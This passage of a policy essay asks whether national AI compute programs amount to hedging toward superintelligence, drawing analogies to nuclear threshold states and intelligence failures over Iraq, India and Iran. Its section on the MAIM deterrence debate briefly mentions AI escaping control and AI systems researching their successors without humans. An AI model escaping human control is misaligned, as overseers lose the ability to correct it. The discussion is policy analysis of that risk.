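| Seven gigafactories, full size | 600,000 | 60% | 19 days |
| UK, 2030 | 109,000 | 11% | 106 days |
| Canada, estimated from its budget | 25,000 | 2.5% | 1.3 years |
| India | up to 38,000 | up to 4% | at least 305 days |
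| Japan, ABCI 3.0 | 6,128 | 0.6% | 5.2 years |
| South Korea, 2030 | 114,000 | 11% | 102 days |

By 2030, a large gigafactory, the British network and the Korean center could each repeat a 2025 frontier training run in about four months, but frontier runs will be larger by then. The first gigafactories should open in mid-2028, and OpenAI's New Mexico site alone should reach 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year. Even at full size, the seven gigafactories together would have about 12 percent as much compute.

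The gigafactory program is the only one of the six that might support an attempt at a frontier model, and only if someone could combine its sites. The EU wants them in at least seven countries, so they would have the same problem with long-distance connections as China's scattered sites. The first-phase figure comes from EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), which is a preliminary outline. It schedules the expansion to full size for the second phase, which depends on the next EU budget.

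South Korea might do better if its companies took part. In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply the country with about 260,000 chips, equivalent to roughly 590,000 H100s. But the government was to receive only about a fifth. Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the internet company Naver would own most of the rest, and they wanted the chips largely for factories, robots and their own services.

Chinese developers have shown that a company can train a good model with much less compute than its American rivals. But in *The Moonshot* (2026), Anton Leicht, who studies AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, warns against relying on the low training costs that some of these developers report, because the figures cover only the final run. A developer also needs compute for experiments, for further training afterwards and for the AI agents that write much of its code. National compute programs could help a country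 produce a useful model some months behind the best, but the country would still be far from able to attempt superintelligence.

### What governments are insuring against

Of the conditions for hedging, intention is the one that all six programs meet least well. The EU comes closest to discussing the right goal. In its AI Continent Action Plan, the European Commission expects the next frontier models to bring a leap toward AGI (quoted in Negele, Juijn et al., 2025, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*). EuroHPC JU calls the gigafactories the foundation of that plan. The Commission therefore had very capable AI in mind when it proposed them, but expecting AGI is different from wanting the option to build superintelligence.

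Negele and colleagues also found that the EU's AI strategies lack the integration that AGI would require. They recommend that the Commission's president order a report on how Europe should prepare. If the EU already had a conversion plan for its data centers, even a secret one, we would expect its public strategies to fit together better.

The intended customers also suggest what the computing capacity is for. Agence Europe reports that France has promised to order €100 million of capacity from any gigafactory on its soil, for public administration, research and hospitals. These users need AI that works reliably and stays available. South Korea comes closer to preparing for the frontier. Its government has funded a competition among domestic developers to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, though that target is still about following the leaders closely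 rather than building something no one else has.

The gigafactories' compute would also be hard to redirect. EuroHPC JU's outline allows gigafactories to handle sensitive military work, restricts who may use the machines, and has a public body oversee each site, with representatives of the Commission and the countries that pay. These rules could keep out a hostile customer, but they would not let a government interrupt everyone else's work for one training run. The EU could secure that right in advance by writing it into the contracts it signs with the winning bidders in 2027.

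Insurance against a cutoff explains the programs much better. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) describes growing concern about digital dependency as the background to the tender. According to Leicht, the American government used export controls in June 2026 to shut down Fable 5, Anthropic's leading model at the time, because of worries about cybersecurity at home. Leicht writes that officials did not seriously consider the effect on allies. Anthropic released a successor in November, but the episode showed that an ally could lose access to the best AI because of a dispute that didn't involve that ally.

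Leicht had earlier distinguished three risks for countries that import AI: prices may rise, suppliers may ration access, or suppliers may cut a country off completely. To protect itself against high prices, a country only needs to be able to switch suppliers. If suppliers ration access, the country needs its own chips to run models because, as Leicht observes, nobody can stockpile AI capability. In a complete cutoff, it also needs a model it can legally run, either an open one or one from a domestic company. The sovereign compute funds mostly protect against rationing, and those that also support domestic developers partly protect against a cutoff.

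A country can address all of these risks without building superintelligence. If a government only wanted its services to keep working, guaranteed access to American models would make much of the spending unnecessary. A government that wanted the option of building superintelligence would still have a reason for the program, because access to American models would not let it build its own. The programs' stated purposes fit a government that wants to keep its services working.

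### How far the comparison with insurance hedging goes

Japan and South Korea resemble Narang's insurance hedgers. They rely on the United States for both nuclear protection and advanced AI, and in both cases the fallback is a domestic capability that they hope not to need. But the United States has promised by treaty to defend Japan, while access to American AI rests mostly on terms of service that companies can change and export rules that Washington can change. Leicht considers the 2025 technology agreement between Britain and the United States one of the closest things to a proper framework for access, but it stalled. Without guaranteed access, governments may have even more reason to build a domestic fallback.

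The fallback is also weaker. Under most of these programs, a country that lost access to the best American models would use older or smaller ones, much as a country that lost its nuclear protector might buy more conventional weapons.

A third difference is how the United States reacts. Japan wins American reassurance by hinting that it might build a nuclear bomb. A hint that Canada or France might build its own frontier model is less alarming, because few American officials would expect the attempt to succeed. Leicht argues that failed attempts at independence would cost the United States export sales, which gives it a reason to offer better terms but hardly a reason to panic. To influence the United States as Japan does, a country would need a program that looked capable of working.

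### Buying insurance from the ally

A more basic weakness of the programs is that most of their chips come from the United States, the country whose help their governments fear losing. El Derecho reports that the EU has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give gigafactory builders access to chips, as part of a trade agreement with the United States. Europe would thus rely on American suppliers, on terms that depend partly on Washington, for computing capacity meant to protect it against American pressure.

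The insurance still has value, because a country can lose access to a model on a foreign server within minutes, while chips already in its own data centers keep working after an embargo. The chips would still need spare parts and software updates, but a well-run site could probably serve hospitals and ministries for years.

The same chips would be much poorer insurance for a government hoping to build superintelligence. The hospitals might not be affected if the stock of chips stopped growing, but the government would soon fall behind the frontier. If frontier clusters grow as fast as the world's AI compute, a site with 10 percent of a frontier cluster's capacity would have less than 1 percent after two years without new chips.

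Nuclear hedgers have also depended on their allies. Japan separates plutonium under a 1988 agreement in which the United States consented in advance. But unlike a stock of chips, Japan's existing plutonium would not become outdated during a cutoff.

Foreign companies may run or use some of the computing that these programs fund. Canada gave the AI company Cohere up to C$240 million toward computing at a new data center that the American company CoreWeave was to run. The EU allows large foreign cloud companies to become the gigafactories' main commercial customers, and Open Future notes that the services they sell may fall outside the EU's sovereignty conditions. In a crisis, an American court or government agency might have some control over chips that Europe was counting on.

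Governments can reduce this dependence by paying for domestic chips, as Japan is doing. EuroHPC JU encourages European hardware, but mainly in the gigafactories' second phase and only where it is competitive. Until such chips are good enough to train large models, a country without American chips would have to use weaker ones or turn to China.

### Imports, specialisation or a joint project

Analysts disagree about what these countries should do. Leicht first argued that they should secure imports by hosting data centers for American developers and negotiating guaranteed access for their agencies and companies in return. For the worst case, he suggested that each country have some high-security computing of its own and share a fallback developer, such as the French company Mistral, that stays somewhat behind the frontier. He warned against expecting such a company to catch up, because a government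 that believes its national champion is making progress may wait too long to get good terms from anyone else.

Song and colleagues also favour access over ownership. They would keep enough domestic compute for critical services such as health care and national security, but they think most countries do not need frontier-scale capacity.

After the Fable 5 shutdown, Leicht proposed a much more ambitious alternative. He argues that if the best models bring decisive economic and military advantages, and the United States can't be trusted to share them, a country needs its own. No middle power could afford this alone, so he proposes a joint project led by the EU, Canada and Australia, which Britain, Japan and South Korea would be welcome to join. His cost estimates are as follows.

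| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class chips and their data centers | $275–300 billion |
| Temporary computing until these open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |
| Payments and subsidies to keep public support | $80 billion |
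| Total | $486–511 billion |

This would be a different kind of program from those governments have now. Its chips would have the computing power of about 6.8 million H100s, more than eleven times the planned capacity of the seven gigafactories. They could finish the assumed training run of 10²⁸ operations in about 43 days. Leicht thinks the project could produce a frontier model about two years after its launch. In the June 2026 interview published by Reed, Leicht expected the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

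The United States could obstruct the project, which would need American chips and, at first, American coding agents. Leicht proposes that the members threaten to withhold things that American AI depends on, above all the Dutch company ASML's machines for making advanced chips. He hopes that Nvidia, which needs those machines indirectly and wants more customers, would then argue for the project in Washington. He calls this a highly risky bet, since it uses up leverage that the same countries could use to secure access.

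Leicht also rejects the cheaper plan of building models that stay a few months behind the leaders. He argues that if the United States restricts its best models, a trailing model won't be good enough, and if it doesn't, importing is cheaper. But a weaker model would still keep a tax office running during a cutoff, and Leicht's own earlier proposal included a trailing model as a fallback. His argument works only if the goal is to preserve strategic equality with the United States. A government that mainly wants to keep its services running can reasonably choose the cheaper option, such as the "good enough" European model that Ward-Jackson and McBride recommend.

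Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, describes four less expensive strategies. A country can specialise in something the AI industry can't do without, as the Netherlands has through ASML. It can align itself fully with the United States or China, as the United Arab Emirates has done by hosting American data centers. It can also pool resources with its neighbours or mix suppliers, as Japan does. Chatham House calls this last strategy hedging, by which it means hedging between great powers. Japan's cloud contracts make it a hedger in this sense, while a different study might call it one because of its plutonium.

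Chatham House expects cooperation on pooled capacity to give the EU more autonomy and bargaining power but not a place among the frontier developers, and the gigafactories fit that expectation.

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, takes superintelligence more seriously than any of these plans do, but advises middle powers against developing frontier AI. It recommends that they use their chip industries, data centers and diplomatic support to obtain access to American models, and credibly threaten to turn to China if Washington refuses. Forethought says they should later insist that any American superintelligence be designed to refuse to crush other countries. It admits that compliance with this second demand would be very hard to verify. The demand might also require the United States to permanently give up some control over its own AI.

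### Which proposals would amount to hedging

Most of these strategies would not be hedging toward superintelligence, even if governments carried them out in full.

| Proposal | Main safeguard | Hedging toward superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Secured imports | Contracts with American developers | No, the country gains little ability of its own |
| Specialisation | Control of an essential supply | No, it provides leverage over others' AI |
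| Mixed suppliers | The ability to switch | No, it is hedging between great powers |
| Pooled European capacity | Shared data centers | Only with a plan to convert them for that goal |
| "Good enough" European model | A prepared substitute | No, it has the form of a hedge but a different goal |
| Forethought's bargaining strategy | Chips and a possible turn to China | No, it leaves development to others |
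| Joint frontier project | An independent frontier developer | Only if the members stopped short on purpose |

The joint project is the hardest to classify. It would provide most of the means, but as Leicht describes it, its members would start training at once and later compete with the leading American developers. That resembles a late attempt to catch up more than a hedge. It could become a hedge if the members reached the frontier, publicly declined to go on to superintelligence and kept the staff and chips to pursue it later. They could then truthfully say that they were holding back, which neither Washington nor Beijing can say of its leading companies.

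The members could also prepare the project without launching it. They might commit the money, choose the sites, recruit the leaders and agree to start work if there is another cutoff like the one in June. Leicht proposes taking over government-owned supercomputers in the project's first months, so a standby version would need a plan for moving existing users off them. If the goal were superintelligence, this would be insurance hedging in nearly the full nuclear sense. Even a frontier model would take two years to produce, so the members would be far from a threshold of three to six months, but perhaps within the few years that Levite's older definition allows.

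But a standby project would be hard to keep ready. The researchers would have little reason to wait for a crisis while American companies offered them work. Leicht estimates that waiting two years would add about $400 billion to the cost, and he doubts that governments will pay even the current price.

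## How such judgements go wrong

Anyone judging a compute program can mistake an economic program for hedging (a false alarm) or a real attempt at superintelligence for an economic program (a missed bid). American intelligence made both kinds of mistake about Iraq's nuclear program within twelve years, and the earlier mistake contributed to the later one.

### What each mistake costs

If other governments mistake a country's compute program for a bid for superintelligence, a country that only wanted data centers for its banks and hospitals may lose its supply of chips or suffer sabotage. It may retaliate, and it will probably trust its accuser less in any later negotiation. If governments overlook a real bid, they have little time to react before one state controls superintelligence or loses control of it. If superintelligence is as powerful as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, those governments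 might get no chance to correct the mistake.

The decision to act depends partly on how much harm each kind of error would cause. Suppose a false alarm causes 1 unit of harm, a missed bid causes 10, and acting in time prevents all 10. If p is the probability of a real bid, acting is better than waiting when 10p is greater than 1 − p, or p is above about 9 percent. If acting would prevent only half the harm, p has to be above about 17 percent. If a missed bid causes 100 units of harm and acting prevents all of it, a probability of 1 percent is enough.

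These numbers are invented, but they show why two officials can agree on the evidence and still disagree about what to do. Someone who considers a missed bid a hundred times worse than a false alarm will want to act against almost any large program, so further evidence hardly matters. The evidence needed also depends on the action. Asking questions through diplomats does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so a low probability can justify it, while bombing a data center requires far better evidence.

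### Iraq, first underestimated and then wrongly accused

In November 1990, American analysts judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated program. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by a presidential commission on American intelligence, recounts their surprise after the Gulf War. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) reports that inspectors found a factory that put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. The hidden program employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

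Analysts had missed the factory partly because they did not expect Iraq to enrich uranium with calutrons, which separate its isotopes with large magnets. The United States had used calutrons for its first bombs in the 1940s and found them slow and inefficient. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* explains that American analysts therefore discounted them and expected Iraq to use centrifuges. *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* adds that intelligence agencies assumed they would detect such a large, energy-intensive technology early. Export controls did not help either, because the magnets needed only iron and copper wire, which the Los Angeles Times (1991) called too common to control.

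In October 2002, the agencies made the opposite mistake. Most of them concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and could have a weapon by the end of the decade. Their main evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had the government's best nuclear experts, thought the tubes were more likely for rockets. But army specialists in conventional weapons called them a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident. After the invasion, investigators found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear program after 1991 and probably wanted the tubes for 81-millimeter rockets.

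*Case Study* criticises analysts for asking whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge but not what use they suited best. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. They had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved". The commission considered their original suspicion reasonable, given Saddam Hussein's record, but found that it had hardened into a presumption. Analysts also feared being surprised again, as they had been in 1991.

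A large cluster of chips resembles the tubes, because it could train a frontier model but may be better suited to its owner's ordinary business. Analysts can misread official statements in a similar way. If an analyst treats a government's denial that it is seeking superintelligence as a sign of hedging, and would have treated an admission as proof of something worse, then no statement could count against the analyst's theory.

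### India's peaceful explosion

American analysts knew India could build a nuclear device before it tested one on May 18, 1974. Canada had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, under lax safeguards. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) publishes the American estimates. In August 1972, analysts thought India could make a device between a few days and a year after deciding to, and that the chance it had decided to test was "roughly even".

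An official review after the test concluded that the estimate should have been 60 to 40 in favor of a decision. That small correction probably wouldn't have changed much. A more serious problem was that few people were looking. In January 1972, State Department analysts warned that India could probably hide its preparations because American agencies gave the subject a fairly low priority. President Nixon and his advisers cared more about Vietnam, Moscow and Beijing, and reporting on India's program fell off in the 20 months before the test.

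American officials had at least one good clue. In June 1972 a Japanese diplomat, Ryohei Murata, told them that India had decided to test a nuclear device in the Thar Desert. He was right about the place and nearly right about the decision, but they discounted his report because it wasn't his ministry's official view. Five months before the explosion, the American embassy thought an early test was less likely than in previous years.

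India called its 1974 test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The State Department had warned India in 1970 that nobody could distinguish such an explosion from a weapons test. A month after the test, an American intelligence memorandum, *Prospects for an Indian Nuclear Force* (1974), raised the possibility that India would build a nuclear force despite its stated purpose. India did build one, but not for a decade or more. The label therefore hid how much India had achieved, but it would also have been wrong to conclude from the test that India was rushing to build an arsenal.

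A government might train a very large AI model and describe it as a scientific project. Whatever the government called it, the training run would show that it could train such a model, but not what it planned to do next.

### What followed for Iran

Most governments could agree on Iran's nuclear capability. After Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent, Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, called it in essence a threshold nuclear weapon state, and the former energy secretary Ernest Moniz also used the term. Levite and Dalton observe that the seriousness of the threat then depended mainly on how one judged the intentions of Iran's leaders, which were much harder to establish.

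In 2012, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu publicly proposed a clearer test, treating enrichment beyond 20 percent as a red line. Iran later went well past it, but Israel did not attack for years. According to Levite and Dalton, Israel attacked in June 2025 only after apparently concluding that Iran was moving beyond the nuclear threshold toward a weapon. They consider it debatable whether Iran would have stayed at the threshold if Israel and the United States had not attacked.

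The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but they left outsiders knowing less about what remained. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors have not been able to check Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent since June 2025. They should normally check such material every month. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, has said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

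On June 12, 2025, Iran had told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) shows that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran now refuses to discuss new inspections while Donald Trump threatens further strikes. Stephen N R reports in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that Iran has raised the prospect of enriching to 90 percent. Calling Iran a threshold state did not by itself cause these wars, since Israel and the United States also feared its missiles and its regional allies. But the attacks did not establish what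 Iran intended, and they may have changed its intentions.

An attack on a data center might have a similar result. It would destroy chips, but researchers could have copies of the model's weights elsewhere and might continue their work at a site nobody had found.

### Why assessors disagree

Levite and Dalton argue that even well-informed experts acting in good faith may disagree about how close a program is to a weapon. People inside the program know its daily work, but they have usually never completed a weapon and may underestimate what remains. Some also promise too much to win approval, as Iraqi scientists did when they offered Saddam Hussein a pace of progress that was not technically possible.

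The head of a national AI laboratory could likewise be wrong in telling a minister that 50,000 more chips would be enough to match the best American models. A foreign spy who then stole the minister's briefing would have an authentic document containing that mistaken estimate.

Foreign assessors, who usually come from countries that already have nuclear weapons, have a different weakness. They may judge a program by how their own country would run it, as the Americans did with Iraq's calutrons. An American analyst who has watched companies build ever larger campuses may look for a Chinese version of Abilene, and could overlook a developer that had found a better training method or rented its chips in Malaysia.

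Both insiders and outsiders also tend to judge a nuclear program by its fissile material, because that is the easiest part to measure. In 1997, American agencies thought Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a weapon, but according to *Case Study*, they could not tell whether that period had already begun. Similarly, a chip count might show that a country needs 145 days for a certain training run, but not whether the run has started or whether anyone there knows how to carry it out.

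Finally, political leaders may exaggerate or play down an estimate to serve other aims, and the uncertainty in chip counts makes this easier. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power have been smuggled into China. If the rest of the country's stock is about 1.34 million, all of China's chips together would need about 178 days to complete the assumed training run of 10²⁸ operations under the low estimate, and 98 days under the high one. A politician who wanted stricter export controls could quote 98 days, and a company that wanted to sell more chips could quote 178.

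It is hard to show how much politics influenced a past estimate. *Case Study* found no evidence that political pressure had changed the judgements about Iraq, but the National Security Archive writes that the White House's concerns encouraged officials to select intelligence that supported its case. Even without direct pressure, leaders influence estimates by deciding which countries their agencies watch closely, as Nixon did with India.

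### How Washington and Beijing read each other

American officials have mostly described China's computing power as a military problem. The Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, arguing that China used such technology to produce advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said that the United States must maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Neither argument depends on superintelligence, since an army can use the same chips to design missiles or analyse satellite images.

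The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project-like program aimed at AGI, but analysts such as William Hannas and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disagree about how far the Chinese state is pursuing AGI.

Beijing mostly describes American policy as an attempt to hold China back. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, responded to the 2022 restrictions by accusing Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Both were complaining that others might shut China out, not accusing Washington of using Stargate to pursue superintelligence.

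Chinese intelligence agencies may take a different view in private. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that Americans should assume Chinese analysts are as alert as they are to the strategic importance of AI. This is a sensible precaution, but they cite no Chinese analyst to support it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think either government could fail to recognise a decisive advance by the other.

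The American and Chinese programs could also mislead observers in the other country. Trump announced Stargate at the White House, so a Chinese official used to state planning might mistake it for a government project. An American might see China's national computing network as proof of central control, without realising how much of the capacity local governments built against Beijing's wishes.

### The dispute over red lines

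Mistaken readings would be especially dangerous under MAIM, a proposed regime of deterrence by sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney identify seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and argue that AI does not clearly meet any of them. Hendrycks, who helped propose MAIM, and his Center for AI Safety colleague Adam Khoja later replied to them and other critics.

| Nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Hendrycks and Khoja's position |
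|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | AI improves in small steps, so it is unclear which one calls for a response | Fully automated AI research is a usable red line |
| A visible attack | Rivals may hide a project or misjudge its abilities | Projects need huge data centers, and most laboratories have lax security |
| A known attacker | Attacks that use AI may be hard to trace | The risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can trace it |
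| Forces that survive to retaliate | Future AI attacks might disable them | MAIM relies on sabotage in advance, not retaliation |
| Reliable strikes | Owners can rebuild, move or bury data centers | Protecting a project takes time and slows it down |
| Weapons that stay under control | AI may escape control | This gives even allies a reason to worry |
| Mutual understanding | Governments do not yet think in these terms | Norms will change as officials see the stakes |

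The two sides differ most over red lines and visibility. Nobody could mistake a nuclear attack for normal activity, whereas a state can approach superintelligence through a long series of ordinary improvements. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems research their successors without human help. They distinguish this from the AI-assisted research that developers do today.

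That line is clearly defined but may be hard for outsiders to detect. Even with access to internal data, METR could only roughly estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge when the last human researchers had stopped contributing, probably with much less information. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also criticises the red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor.

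David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving rivals too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. They add that inspections could support an earlier red line, with a wider margin of safety.

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work, but they expect governments to clarify the limits through talks and, if necessary, small acts of sabotage.

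They are probably right that a vague threat can deter. But bringing down a power grid is plainly hostile, while training a better model is normal business, so a company may not know which of its next projects will alarm a foreign government. Wildeford and Delaney add that the target of sabotage might dismiss the threat as a bluff, or escalate in response.

One of Hendrycks and Khoja's arguments could lead to a false alarm. They write that if a rival protects its project against sabotage and refuses transparency and negotiation, other states will have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. But companies also tighten security to stop thieves, and any country that has suffered sabotage would want to protect itself against more. Other states would then be treating the country's self-defense as evidence against it, as happened with Iraq's explanation of the tubes.

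Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They wrote in September 2025, before the second war and more than a year without inspections. Iran's experience supports their view that states will use force against a program they fear, but gives less support to their hope that sabotage will lead to greater transparency.

### How an accusation can come true

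A government that other countries wrongly accuse of hedging may start to act like a hedger. If they cut off its chip supply, it has reason to stockpile chips and develop its own. If they threaten its data centers, it has reason to scatter, guard or hide them, and to plan which machines would take over important work. Analysts treat several of these measures as signs of hedging.

A government's plan for requisitioning chips is weaker evidence of hedging after an accusation than before it. Once accused, even a government with no interest in superintelligence may fear a cutoff and so have a reason to write such a plan. Finding one should then raise the probability of hedging much less, and an analyst who ignored the effect of the accusation would be far too confident that the government was hedging.

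The accusation may also change what the government wants. Officials who began by protecting their data centers may decide that they will be safe only if they can build superintelligence themselves. Levite and Dalton warn that pressure on a nuclear program can strengthen those who want to stop it, but also those who want to speed it up or expand it. In 1972, American diplomats in Canada expected that any pressure on India not to test a nuclear device would make a test more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh warns about American talk of a Chinese AI race out of the same concern.

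Ignoring a program can also encourage it. Levite and Dalton point out that a state whose nuclear option nobody takes seriously may expand its program to make the option more credible. A country that hoped to trade its AI program for access to American models might likewise expand that program if Washington dismissed it as harmless.

Analysts can partly allow for these effects by dating the evidence. China planned its western data center hubs in 2021, before the American chip restrictions of October 2022. Its goal of training one model on chips from several manufacturers followed the restrictions. We would expect this order if China was insuring itself against a cutoff, but a decision to hedge toward superintelligence in response to the restrictions could also have produced it.
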